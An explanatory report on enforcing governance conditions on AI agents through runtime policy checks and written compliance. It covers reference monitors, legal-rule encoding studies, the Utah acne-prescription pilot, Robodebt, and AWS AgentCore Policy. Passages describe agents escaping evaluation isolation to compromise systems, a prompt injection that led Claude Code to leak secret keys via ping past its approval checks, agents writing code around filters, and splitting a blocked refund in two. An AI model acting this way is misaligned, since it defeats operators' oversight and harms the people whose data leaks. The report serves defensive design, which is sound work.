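# Automated Checks on AI Actions and Written Compliance Records: What Each Can Enforce and Prove

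## Two ways to show that an AI system keeps to its conditions

Companies, public bodies and regulators attach conditions to what an AI system may do. A hospital may accept AI-drafted prescriptions if a doctor approves each one. A bank may forbid its customer-service software to send account records outside the firm, and a statute may ban some uses altogether. The operator then has to show that the system keeps to these conditions, and can do so in broadly two ways. One is to write the conditions down, make people responsible for them, keep records and have an auditor examine those records later. The other is to write a program that checks each action against the conditions before it takes effect and can stop it. Most working arrangements combine the two.

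### AI agents and tool calls

The automated approach matters mainly for AI agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, where a language model determines at run time which actions, in what order and how many. A language model produces only text, so it acts through tools, such as database queries, web requests, e-mail or code execution. Typically, the surrounding software gives the model the task and a description of each tool. The model generates a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an e-mail. The software parses the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the text from which the model generates its next step. The loop repeats until the model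 produces a final answer or the software halts it.

A model's tool call has no effect on the outside world until the system executes it, so any check that can stop the action has to run between the call and its execution.

The loop also makes agents hard to test in advance. Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps an execution path, and report paths that run from a handful of steps to thousands. The same agent may take different paths on two runs of the same task, so a tester has no single behaviour to verify. A breach may also come from a combination of steps that are harmless on their own. For example, an agent that reads a confidential database and then e-mails a supplier may leak confidential data.

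### Conditions, records and checks

A *governance condition* is a requirement that an AI system's action must meet, set by law, a regulator or an organisation's own rules. An *approval condition* is a governance condition that requires a named person or body to agree to an action before it proceeds. *Documentation-based compliance* means using written policies, assessments, technical files and audits to show that conditions are met. *Runtime enforcement* means testing a proposed action against encoded conditions before it takes effect, with the power to stop it.

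A shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds and require a manager's approval for any refund above $500. Under documentation-based compliance, the shop puts the rule in a handbook, managers file their approvals, and an auditor later checks a sample of refunds against those records. Under runtime enforcement, an *enforcement point* holds each refund the agent proposes before it reaches the payment tool. A separate program, the *policy engine*, checks the amount and any approval on file against the rule and returns a decision. If a $700 refund has no approval, the enforcement point blocks it before it reaches the bank.

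*Policy-as-code* means writing such rules in a formal, versioned language that a program can evaluate. It often accompanies runtime enforcement but can exist without it. If the shop runs its encoded refund rule every night on the previous day's payments, it has policy-as-code but no runtime enforcement, because the money has already been paid out.

### Before, during and after the action

An organisation can test a condition before it deploys the system, at the moment the system acts, or afterwards.

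Before deployment, an organization can assess the risks, run trials and choose which tools the agent gets. Withholding a tool is the strongest of these measures. An agent without access to e-mail cannot send e-mail, whatever text the model generates, unless it can also run code and so build a substitute. Kaptein and colleagues accept such access control as genuine enforcement, but point out that it usually doesn't take into account what the agent did earlier. An agent with permission to read a database and send e-mail can leak the database, and its permissions are the same whether or not it does. Trials are limited because they cover only some of the paths an agent could take.

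At the moment of action the particulars exist: this recipient, this amount, this patient. A refusal now prevents the breach outright. Kaptein and colleagues describe a check of this kind as a function

*p* = *f*(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation),

where *p* is the probability that the action would violate a policy. The function is deterministic in the sense that the same inputs always give the same *p*, even though the model's own behaviour varies from run to run. Ordinary access control is then the special case in which *f* ignores the path. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it supports a claim about which rules a check could express, and not about how well such checks perform. Human approval belongs to this moment too, since an enforcement point can hold an action while a person considers it.

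After an AI system has acted, reviewers can read logs, sample cases and follow up complaints. They have information that nobody had earlier, above all how things turned out. They can prevent a repetition and may limit the damage, for instance by cancelling a prescription before the pharmacy fills it, but they cannot recall data that has left the firm. Staff who expect an audit also tend to take more care, but this deterrence does not block any individual action.

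### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

Many developers state their conditions in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with its task. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent instructed to "never send emails containing customer data without approval". The instruction makes such emails less likely but does not prevent them, because the model generates each step from all the text it is given, and the instruction is only one influence on the result. If the model still generates the forbidden tool call, the software runs it like any other, because no component is there to block it.

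Small failure rates also add up over long paths. Suppose an instruction has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing at each relevant step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one failure over a thousand such steps is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

Attackers make matters worse through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a support ticket or a web page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)*, a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security firms, attributes this problem to the design of language models, which process trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. Developers can mark the boundary between the two, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got round the marking. The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component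 and enforcing the rules outside it, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs.

Developers can also build checks into the agent itself, which Kaptein and colleagues class as self-regulation. An output filter in the agent's code, for example, does more than a prompt because it can block a message. But an agent that can write code can in principle write code that avoids the filter, and nobody can audit or update the filter independently of the agent.

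Prompts are still useful. A model that mostly follows its instructions proposes fewer forbidden actions, so the external check has fewer to refuse and human reviewers have less to review.

### Older ideas behind runtime enforcement

Computer security researchers developed this arrangement long before language models. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that stands between programs and the data they want to use and permits only authorised access. Anderson set three requirements for it: nobody can tamper with it, the system invokes it on every access, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the second requirement *complete mediation*, which is now its usual name. For an AI agent, complete mediation means that every governed action must pass an enforcement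 point before it can take effect.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these requirements to agents. Its reference monitor may consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy on outgoing network traffic, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action. The monitor must also withstand attempts by the model itself to get around it. The paper cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

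Interception alone would not have been enough to stop most of the eleven attacks on real agents that the paper examines. The paper attributes a failure to control the flow of information to all eleven, but a failure of complete mediation to only three. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys and send them out inside a network lookup. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which was enough to send the keys out.

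The separation of enforcement point and policy engine comes from access control. XACML, a standard that the industry body OASIS adopted in 2003, separates a policy enforcement point, which intercepts a request, from a policy decision point, which evaluates the rules and returns an answer. An organisation can then keep its rules in one place, apply them across many systems and change them without rewriting each application.

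The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that the architecture of software regulates conduct alongside law, social norms and markets. Software can make copying impossible, whereas a law against it leaves people able to copy and threatens them with a penalty afterwards. Lessig thought this was useful but also dangerous, because whoever writes the code makes rules that may never go through public lawmaking. The security literature has a narrower version of this worry. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what users and organisations intended, and treats verifying this as an open research problem.

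### A working case: acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first-time prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported a price from $4.99 a month and three stages of physician review. The pilot's legal basis is a regulatory mitigation agreement. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office may adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. It must act together with the agency that regulates the industry, which in this case is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and covers only the activities in the company's proposal and safety protocol,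 which it incorporates as a schedule. All parties must sign any amendment.

Patients verify their identity, give consent, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the service as open to adults, offering only topical treatments and excluding severe acne. The company states that the system can only select treatments from pre-approved pathways.

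Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them afterwards. From then on physicians review only a sample. Published accounts disagree on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician in the first stage, daily review in the second and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, describes independent approval by two physicians, then review of every case at least weekly, and then a monthly sample of 10 percent plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. The company's version is probably more reliable. The discrepancy is minor for a human reader, but a programmer would have to settle it before writing any code, because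 a prescription with one approval would pass a check that requires one and fail a check that requires two.

Some of the pilot's conditions look well suited to a program, and others do not:

| Condition | What a program could test | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month term | The date | Nothing of substance |
| Adults only | Age from the identity check | Whether the identity is genuine |
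| Pre-approved treatments only | Whether the treatment is on the list | Whether it suits this patient |
| No severe acne | The severity grade on file | Whether the grade is right |
| Physician approval, first 100 patients | Whether a valid approval of this prescription exists | Whether the physician studied the case |
| No transfer of user data, with listed exceptions | Whether the recipient is on a list | Whether the disclosure was necessary |
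| "Reasonable protections" against data leaks | Some components, such as software integrity checks | Whether the whole is reasonable |
| An "effective plan" to monitor and minimise risk | Whether a plan is on file | Whether it is effective |

The treatment list is the easiest of these to check because the designers first narrowed the system's options. A check on free-form prescriptions would be much harder to build. A program can check only part of the data rule. The Utah Office of AI Policy agreement forbids the company to sell, lease, license or otherwise transfer user data to any third party, but then permits disclosure to, among others, technical providers, pharmacies and anyone the patient designates. A program can compare a recipient with a list and look for a record of consent. However, the exception for pharmacies covers disclosure "solely as necessary" to fill prescriptions or deliver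 care, and somebody has to judge what was necessary.

Even the numerical conditions give weaker assurance than they appear to. By the company's account, moving to the next stage requires 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A program can compute the percentage, but a system can reach it by luck. If the company measured agreement on one prescription for each of the first 100 patients, a system whose true rate of agreement was only 92 percent would still score 95 or better about 18 percent of the time. The final stage relies on sampling. A random 10 percent sample has a one-in-ten chance of including any particular bad prescription, and about an even chance of including at least one of seven. The separate review of side effects helps with errors that cause visible harm but does little to catch a treatment that fails to work.

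Physician approval is the condition on which most of the safety case rests in the first stage, and Utah officials have since tried to define what such a review must involve. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation of 24 November 2026 that defines "meaningful review". A licensed clinician has to judge the particular output for the particular patient, must do so before the patient receives it, and must be free to alter or refuse it. Five practices would not count:

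- checking only a sample of the outputs;
- checking after the output has reached the patient;
- confirming merely that the system ran or that a form is complete;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the one at hand.

A program can rule out sampling, late review and approval by default, because these depend on the order of events. It could also count a clinician's cases and time each review, but whether four minutes was enough for a particular patient is a medical judgement. Checking only that an approval field contains a name does little more than confirm that a form is complete. By the draft's definition, the later stages of the Nolla pilot would not count as meaningful review, though the draft would still permit such systems under a mitigation agreement.

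The state's agreement cannot settle whether the system needed federal review, and neither can a check confirming that every prescription came from the approved list. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration needed to review before the pilot began.

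## Turning legal text into executable rules

Most governance conditions are first written in prose documents that, like the Utah agreement, mix facts a program can test with matters of judgement. Anyone automating such a document has to separate the two before writing code.

### What a provision contains

A provision usually includes facts that a system can read from its records, such as a date, an amount or a name on a list. It may also include a *procedural duty*, such as notifying a regulator, keeping a record or hearing an objection. The hardest part to automate is the *open-textured term*, a word such as "reasonable" or "significant" that takes judgement to apply to a case.

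The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made open texture a central idea of *The Concept of Law* (1961), arguing that general words have a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought better drafting could not remove the fringe, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they want in those they did not foresee. People applying a written rule have to decide doubtful cases as they arise, but a programmer who encodes the rule has to decide them all in advance.

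In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets it before people act ("no faster than 90 km/h"), while a standard gets it afterwards, when a court decides whether a given speed was reasonable. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are more worthwhile where the same situation recurs often. On this account, rules suit an AI agent that takes the same sort of action thousands of times a day. But a programmer who encodes a standard has replaced it with a rule, while the courts go on applying the standard. If the law requires notice "without unreasonable delay" and the program allows 72 hours, the operator can pass every check and still be in breach.

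### Six provisions, sorted

| Provision | Facts a system could read | Open-textured terms | Procedural duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch notification duty for wind turbines | Rotor diameter, location, size of the wind farm, whether it generates electricity | Almost none | Notify the authorities before building |
| German minimum volumes for hospital procedures | Number of procedures, threshold for the year | "Justified substantial doubts" | Insurers' review |
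| GDPR Article 20, data portability | Request received, automated processing, consent or contract on file | Adverse effect on other people's rights | Hand over the data in a machine-readable format |
| GDPR Article 22, automated decisions | Whether an employee signed off, consent on file | "Solely" automated, "similarly significantly" affects, "necessary" for a contract | Offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
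| AI Act Article 5, biometric categorisation | Type of data, customer, declared purpose | What counts as inferring race or belief, scope of the law-enforcement exception | None; it is a ban |
| Maryland data breach law, delayed notice | Date on which the police lifted their objection, date of the notice | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | Notify the people affected |

The wind turbine rule is close to ideal for a program, and the Dutch government's permit portal already runs a coded version. The rule needs four yes-or-no answers, as Graus (2026) describes in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*. The duty to notify applies if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea. Otherwise, there is no duty to notify.

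The German rule also has a numerical threshold, a minimum number of procedures for a hospital that wants to offer certain treatments. A hospital below the threshold may still qualify, depending on whether its insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about its numbers. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, found that the share of below-threshold sites that qualified rose from 34 to 64 percent within four years of decisions. A program that tested only the number would have wrongly refused about a third of these sites at the start and nearly two thirds at the end.

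Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As with the physicians' approvals in Utah, a log can show that an employee pressed "approve" but not that the employee made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A programmer therefore cannot determine whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing just by checking for human approval at the last step.

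Article 5 of the AI Act bans several practices, including the use of systems that categorise people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. A runtime check could refuse an explicit request to guess someone's race from a photograph. It would be less likely to catch a system that sorts faces into unlabelled groups that happen to correlate with race.

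A program can handle part of even a vague deadline. Korean privacy law requires organisations to tell people about a data breach "without delay". *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an organisation told people soon after its investigation ended, although the duty had begun four months earlier, when the police first reported the breach. A program can cover some of what Hart calls the core of the rule by recording that starting date and raising an alarm after a few days. It can leave a person to judge the doubtful cases in between, which Hart calls the fringe.

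### How much of a document a program can test

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity et al., 2025) estimates how much of a whole document is testable. Its pipeline splits the text into paragraphs and uses a language model to extract each obligation as a structured record showing whom it binds, under what conditions, with what exceptions, and what evidence would show compliance. The pipeline then merges duplicates, and a model marks a rule as testable if an objective pass-or-fail check exists.

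| Document | Distinct rules | Testable | Testable from the system's inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 8–15 (high-risk systems) | 51 | 33.3% | 0 rules |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US, voluntary) | 117 | 43.6% | 7 rules |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 rules |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% | 31 rules |

The last column matters most for runtime enforcement, because a check before an action works mainly with the system's input and pending output. The evidence for the other testable rules is in logs, configuration files, access settings and documents. The AI Act's zero is unsurprising, since Articles 8 to 15 mostly cover how providers must manage risk, data and documentation. HIPAA regulates particular uses and disclosures of patient data, which are much more like an agent's actions.

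These figures are rough, especially for the AI Act. In the AI Act, the pipeline found a matching rule for only 55 percent of the passages that human annotators had marked as containing rules, compared with 71 to 76 percent in the other documents. Processing the documents cost only about $20, while an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes for each rule.

### Choosing which conditions to enforce at the moment of action

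An organisation that can encode a condition may still have good reason to check it at some other time. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a method for deciding when to check. The method restates an objective from a standard or company policy as seven items: who acts, the type of action, the resource affected, the precondition, the decision (allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log), the evidence to keep and the person accountable. An objective that doesn't specify all seven is too vague to enforce as it stands.

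Koch then scores the result on six criteria. A condition suits runtime enforcement if:

- the harm has to be stopped before the action, because later review would come too late;
- the system can observe the relevant facts beforehand;
- the rule is crisp;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
- logs can show clearly what the control did.

The remaining steps assign the condition to system design, runtime checks, later audit or a combination, and name the evidence and the owner. Doubtful or high-impact decisions go to a person. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, a list of approved vendors and a requirement for human approval above €5,000 both score high. A requirement that supplier rankings stay "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, so it goes to the ranking's designers and to periodic audits.

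The method is plausible, but Koch reports no trial of it and gives the criteria no weights. The criteria can also conflict, because timing and reversibility measure how much a condition needs a runtime check, whereas the others measure whether such a check would work. For example, Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and that ban scores high on need but low on feasibility. Sending such cases to a person helps only if the program can recognise them as doubtful.

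### Earlier programs for the law

Researchers have encoded statutes for about half a century. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) traces the work back to McCarty's TAXMAN, a 1977 system that reasoned about tax law. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and if-then rules and the computer derives the consequences. Much of the Act can be written this way, such as the rule that a person born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there. For terms such as "good character", the program had to rely on the user's answer.

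Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for legislation, in 2021. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that Catala is based on the observation that statutes state general rules and then add exceptions. A programmer can write each exception as separate code beside the clause it comes from, and the language determines which one prevails. A lawyer can then compare text and code clause by clause. Bae reports that a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, an older encoding.

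Experts wrote all these programs by hand. Language models now do much of the drafting, but the steps are still the same: extract the obligation, define its inputs, write the rule and its exceptions, test it on cases and have a lawyer review it.

### Extracting the obligation

The translator first finds the sentences that oblige, forbid or permit something. This can be hard because a legal rule may begin in one paragraph and end in another, with its exceptions somewhere else. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the data breach laws of 13 US states. The model turned each paragraph into Python code, and automatic tests compared the result with a version written by hand.

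On the laws held back for testing, 99 percent of the model's code ran, but a single attempt got every element of a paragraph right only about 40 percent of the time. Given three attempts, the model produced at least one fully correct version for 62 percent of paragraphs. It did well on definitions but poorly on exemptions and on the relations between rules, such as which clause is an exception to which, even though those relations often decide a case.

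Even the correct versions would not produce decisions by themselves. They encode the structure of the law but keep its wording as text. Maryland's "as soon as reasonably practicable," for example, is stored as a string of characters, and someone still has to replace it with a test that the program can run.

### Defining the inputs

The translator next lists the facts the rule needs and decides where each will come from. An experiment by Graus suggests that this step deserves an expert's time. GPT-5.1 regenerated 95 decision models from the Dutch portal from the legal text, with different kinds of help. Giving it a list of the required inputs and outputs made the generated models 37 to 54 percent more similar in structure to the official ones, but labels marking who does what to whom added little.

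On average, the generated models agreed with the official ones on only 51 to 53 percent of test scenarios. This is a weak result because 45 of the 95 models give yes-or-no answers, which a coin toss would match half the time.

Correct rules can also fail when the facts they are applied to are wrong. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a GDPR monitor on agents for retail support, airline service, clinical data and customer identity checks. Given correct facts, the monitor stopped every attack and raised no false alarms. When the researchers introduced errors into 10 percent of the extracted facts and left the rules unchanged, up to 12 percent of attacks succeeded and the false alarm rate rose to as much as 16 percent.

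A missing input is harder to detect than a wrong one. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had language models encode GDPR articles and apply them to invented cases. In one case, a manufacturer hires a health provider to assess its machine operators. The provider may process their medical data under an exception for occupational medicine. The manufacturer then asks for the operators' anxiety scores and medication records for workforce planning. The generated rule had no input for which organisation was using the data, so the program applied the provider's exception to the manufacturer and approved an unlawful use. The code ran correctly and its logic was consistent, but human reviewers found the error.

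### Writing the rule and its exceptions

Article 20 of the GDPR shows what a successful translation looks like. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues single out as a good one, a person has the right to receive their data under these conditions:

right = request ∧ own data ∧ (consent ∨ contract) ∧ automated processing ∧ ¬harm to others' rights

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula determines whether the right exists, separately from whether the company respects it. In another case, the models added a verified identity as a further condition of the right. A company may well check who is asking before it hands over data, but that check is a procedural safeguard, and the person has the right whether or not the company has carried it out.

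Exceptions also need an order of priority. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a study of traffic rules in Prolog, found that a language model captured many "unless" clauses but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules prevails. Models may also add premises that have no basis in the source text. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found such premises in translations, including assumptions of harm.

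Kim and colleagues handle the structure by giving every provision the same form. One condition determines whether the provision applies, another determines whether the organisation complied, and an "effect" records how the provision changes others, for instance by lifting a consent requirement. A language model drafts the code. A verifier, also a language model, then scores the draft from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including logical completeness and valid syntax, and returns corrections for up to ten rounds. Without this loop, the code did not run at all. Further rounds made the results worse, and after 14 the score on Korean cases had dropped by 16 points.

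To apply the code, the system breaks each condition into questions about who, what, when and where. It answers each question with true or false, or with "none" if the file doesn't contain the answer. The question about time revealed a language model's error in one case. An agency passed 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. The model treated the publication as compliance, although the law requires that people be able to look up the details at any time.

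Kim and colleagues measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of real violations found (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision). Their system scored 90.7 out of 100 on AI Act cases, 61.2 on GDPR cases and 55.3 on a set of 406 decisions by Korea's privacy regulator. The best competing methods scored 87.6, 57.8 and 43.0. On the Korean cases the system found 80 percent of the violations, but its F1 score implies that only about 42 percent of its alarms were correct. It used a small model from 2024 to answer the factual questions, so a current one might do better. Kim and colleagues concede that their loop confirms that the procedure is well formed, but not that the code preserves the meaning of the statute. A better model would not remove that limit.

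The encoded rule must also be the one that applied on the date of the case. Bae encoded the Korean definition of a small or medium enterprise and compared the results, year by year, with what 1,677 listed companies had disclosed about their own status. A transitional clause in a 2014 decree let companies that qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. A programmer who worked only from the main text of the statute would have missed this clause, and adding it raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent.

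### Testing the rule on cases

Code can run without errors and still encode the wrong rule. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 translate four short English rules, and three of the translations failed in this way:

- People without a tie, and blond people, had to leave the room. The program sent everybody out, including a woman with a tie who was not blond.
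- A secretary had to note down whatever a manager was obliged to do. The program never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 had written the correct expected answer in a comment next to a test that returned the opposite.
- A satellite had to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station counted as zero kilometres away.

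Wiles accepted all three at the time and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. In three of the four tests of the tie rule, the expected answer happened to be the one the program always gave. The study used a single session with a model version from January 2024, so it gives no useful error rate for current systems, but it does show how easily a motivated reviewer can approve code that looks plausible but is wrong.

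Recent models do much better at this kind of translation. In November 2026 Bae had four of them write the Korean company rule as a program. Given the relevant provisions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that agreed with Bae's on 98.9 percent of cases. The model's programs agreed with the companies' disclosures on only 89.0 percent of cases, almost the same rate as Bae's (89.1 percent). The model had reproduced Bae's reading of the law, apparently including Bae's mistakes.

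Bae concludes that people who test a legal program against their own reading of the law can overstate how well it works. The disclosures are independent of the programmer, as a test standard needs to be, but companies assess themselves and may make mistakes. Bae's rule also leaves out the tests for ownership by larger groups, which seem to account for about a third of the disagreements.

The behavioural trial by Datla and colleagues lacks this independence. They added three HIPAA rules to an AI assistant, covering permitted uses of patient data, genetic data in insurance underwriting, and payments for marketing. Across 60 prompts, some of them disguised or spread over several requests, the violation rate fell from 34 to 5 percent. An AI model graded each reply against the encoded rule. The trial is therefore good evidence that the rules changed the assistant's behaviour, but it doesn't show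 whether they state HIPAA correctly.

### Comparing translations with a solver

A team without an answer key can still compare several independent translations of the same provision. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models from nine companies each formalise ten EU provisions. Each of the 90 formalisations is a tree of yes-or-no conditions with the legal outcome at the top. The models used different words and levels of detail, so another language model first matched the conditions that meant the same thing. Of the 360 pairs of formalisations of the same provision, 304 shared enough structure for a meaningful comparison.

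A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looked for cases on which the two trees of a pair disagree. A simplified version of the AI Act's biometric ban shows how this works. Let *R* mean that a system infers race from biometric data, *L* that it does so for law enforcement, and *A* that the data were lawfully acquired. One reading exempts all law enforcement, and the other exempts it only if the data were lawfully acquired:

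prohibited₁ = *R* ∧ ¬*L*

prohibited₂ = *R* ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *A*)

The solver receives the statement "prohibited₁ differs from prohibited₂" and searches for values that make it true. The only combination that does is *R* and *L* true and *A* false. The first reading allows a police system that works on unlawfully acquired data, and the second forbids it.

A person could check all eight combinations of three inputs by hand. Forty inputs have about a trillion combinations, but a solver can rule out large groups of them at once. The procedure also drops every input that makes no difference, which reduces each disagreement to a short list of facts, and it repeats until it has covered every disagreement. A language model then turns some of these disagreements into short stories for a lawyer to read.

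About half of the 304 pairs of trees were logically equivalent. The rest disagreed on at least one possible case, and some disagreed on thousands. The structural overlap between two trees had almost no correlation with the number of disagreements.

Eight of the nine models split evenly over how the law-enforcement exception applies to a system, sold to police forces, that infers race from facial geometry. The formalisations by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 classified it as a prohibited practice, and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 did not. The ninth model's tree did not contain this fork. Legal commentators also disagree about the clause. Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil society groups argue for a narrower reading. A company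 that asked only one model for a translation would have received one side of this dispute as working code, with no sign that the clause was disputed.

The solver cannot find errors that two translations share, because it only compares the formulas with each other, not with a correct answer. For example, when Kimi and GLM-5.1 translated the EU rule on unfair contract terms, the solver exposed an error in Kimi's version, which required two conditions where either is enough. But both versions also wrongly assumed that a term counts as not individually negotiated only if someone drafted it in advance, and comparing them could not reveal that error. Language models learn from much the same texts, so they probably share more errors than nine lawyers working separately would. Each model also saw only the article itself, without the related provisions or official guidance that a lawyer would consult.

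### Legal review

A lawyer can catch shared errors, supply the missing context and notice when a program gives a definite answer to a question that the law leaves open. Review works better when the lawyer sees how the program decides specific cases, rather than the code alone. A lawyer might overlook a misplaced "and" in the code, but will see at once that something is wrong if the program lets a factory read its workers' anxiety scores.

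A contested reading of a law remains contested after review. Bae had to decide whether companies that kept their old status until March 2018 could then claim a further three-year grace period. The clause supports two readings, and Bae found no court decision or official interpretation on the point. The disclosures matched the stricter reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two differ. A practising lawyer agreed with that reading but recommended presenting both.

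Lawyers may also disagree with each other. Bae cites a study in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act and produced different versions unless they first agreed on the key terms. A reviewer's signature therefore records that one competent person accepted one reading. An organisation that keeps the rejected readings on file can find the affected decisions if a court later prefers one of those readings.

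### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a rule that had no legal basis. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with annual income data from the tax office. It spread the annual figure evenly over the year and raised a debt for any apparent overpayment. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the method failed for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and properly claimed benefits. Averaging would assign this person $1,000 in every fortnight, including those without any work.

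By late 2016 Australia's Robodebt scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal journal LSJ. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaged income in individual cases, but the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. It ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

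A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the income provisions of the Social Security Act, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). The government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Testing the software against its specification would not have exposed the problem, because the specification called for averaging.

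## How a policy engine decides on a single action

Once a team has written its rules in code, the policy engine must apply them to every action the agent proposes, using only the facts available at that moment. In March and April 2026, Amazon and Microsoft released products that do this, and their documentation shows how the check works and where it can fail.

### One refund, from tool call to log entry

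AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a service for running AI agents called Bedrock AgentCore. Its policy component, AgentCore Policy, checks tool calls against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for decisions about access. AWS's *Policy Overview* uses the example of a $450 refund, which goes through these steps:

1. The model generates a call to the refund tool, with order number 12345 and an amount of 450. The agent's software sends the call in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.
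2. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and holds it.
3. The gateway reads the identity token that came with the call. The token is a signed record of claims about the user, in this case the user name "refund-agent" and the role "admin".
4. The gateway assembles a request with four parts: the user, the tool, the gateway itself and the arguments of the call.
5. The policy engine compares the request with its rules. The example has one rule, which permits "refund-agent" to process refunds below $500.
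6. The rule matches, so the engine returns "allow" and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. If the amount were $700, no rule would match and the tool would never receive the call.
7. AWS's monitoring service logs the decision.

Some facts in the request are more trustworthy than others. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes them by their source. The model cannot alter the claims in the signed token, but it writes the arguments of the tool call. A rule can restrict those arguments to permitted values, but a permitted value may still be wrong. For example, the rule above would allow a $450 refund on a $45 order.

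When the policy engine refuses an action, the model typically receives the refusal as text and generates another step, which may try to get the same result another way. An agent that cannot refund $700 might issue two refunds of $350, and only a rule that takes earlier actions into account could prevent this.

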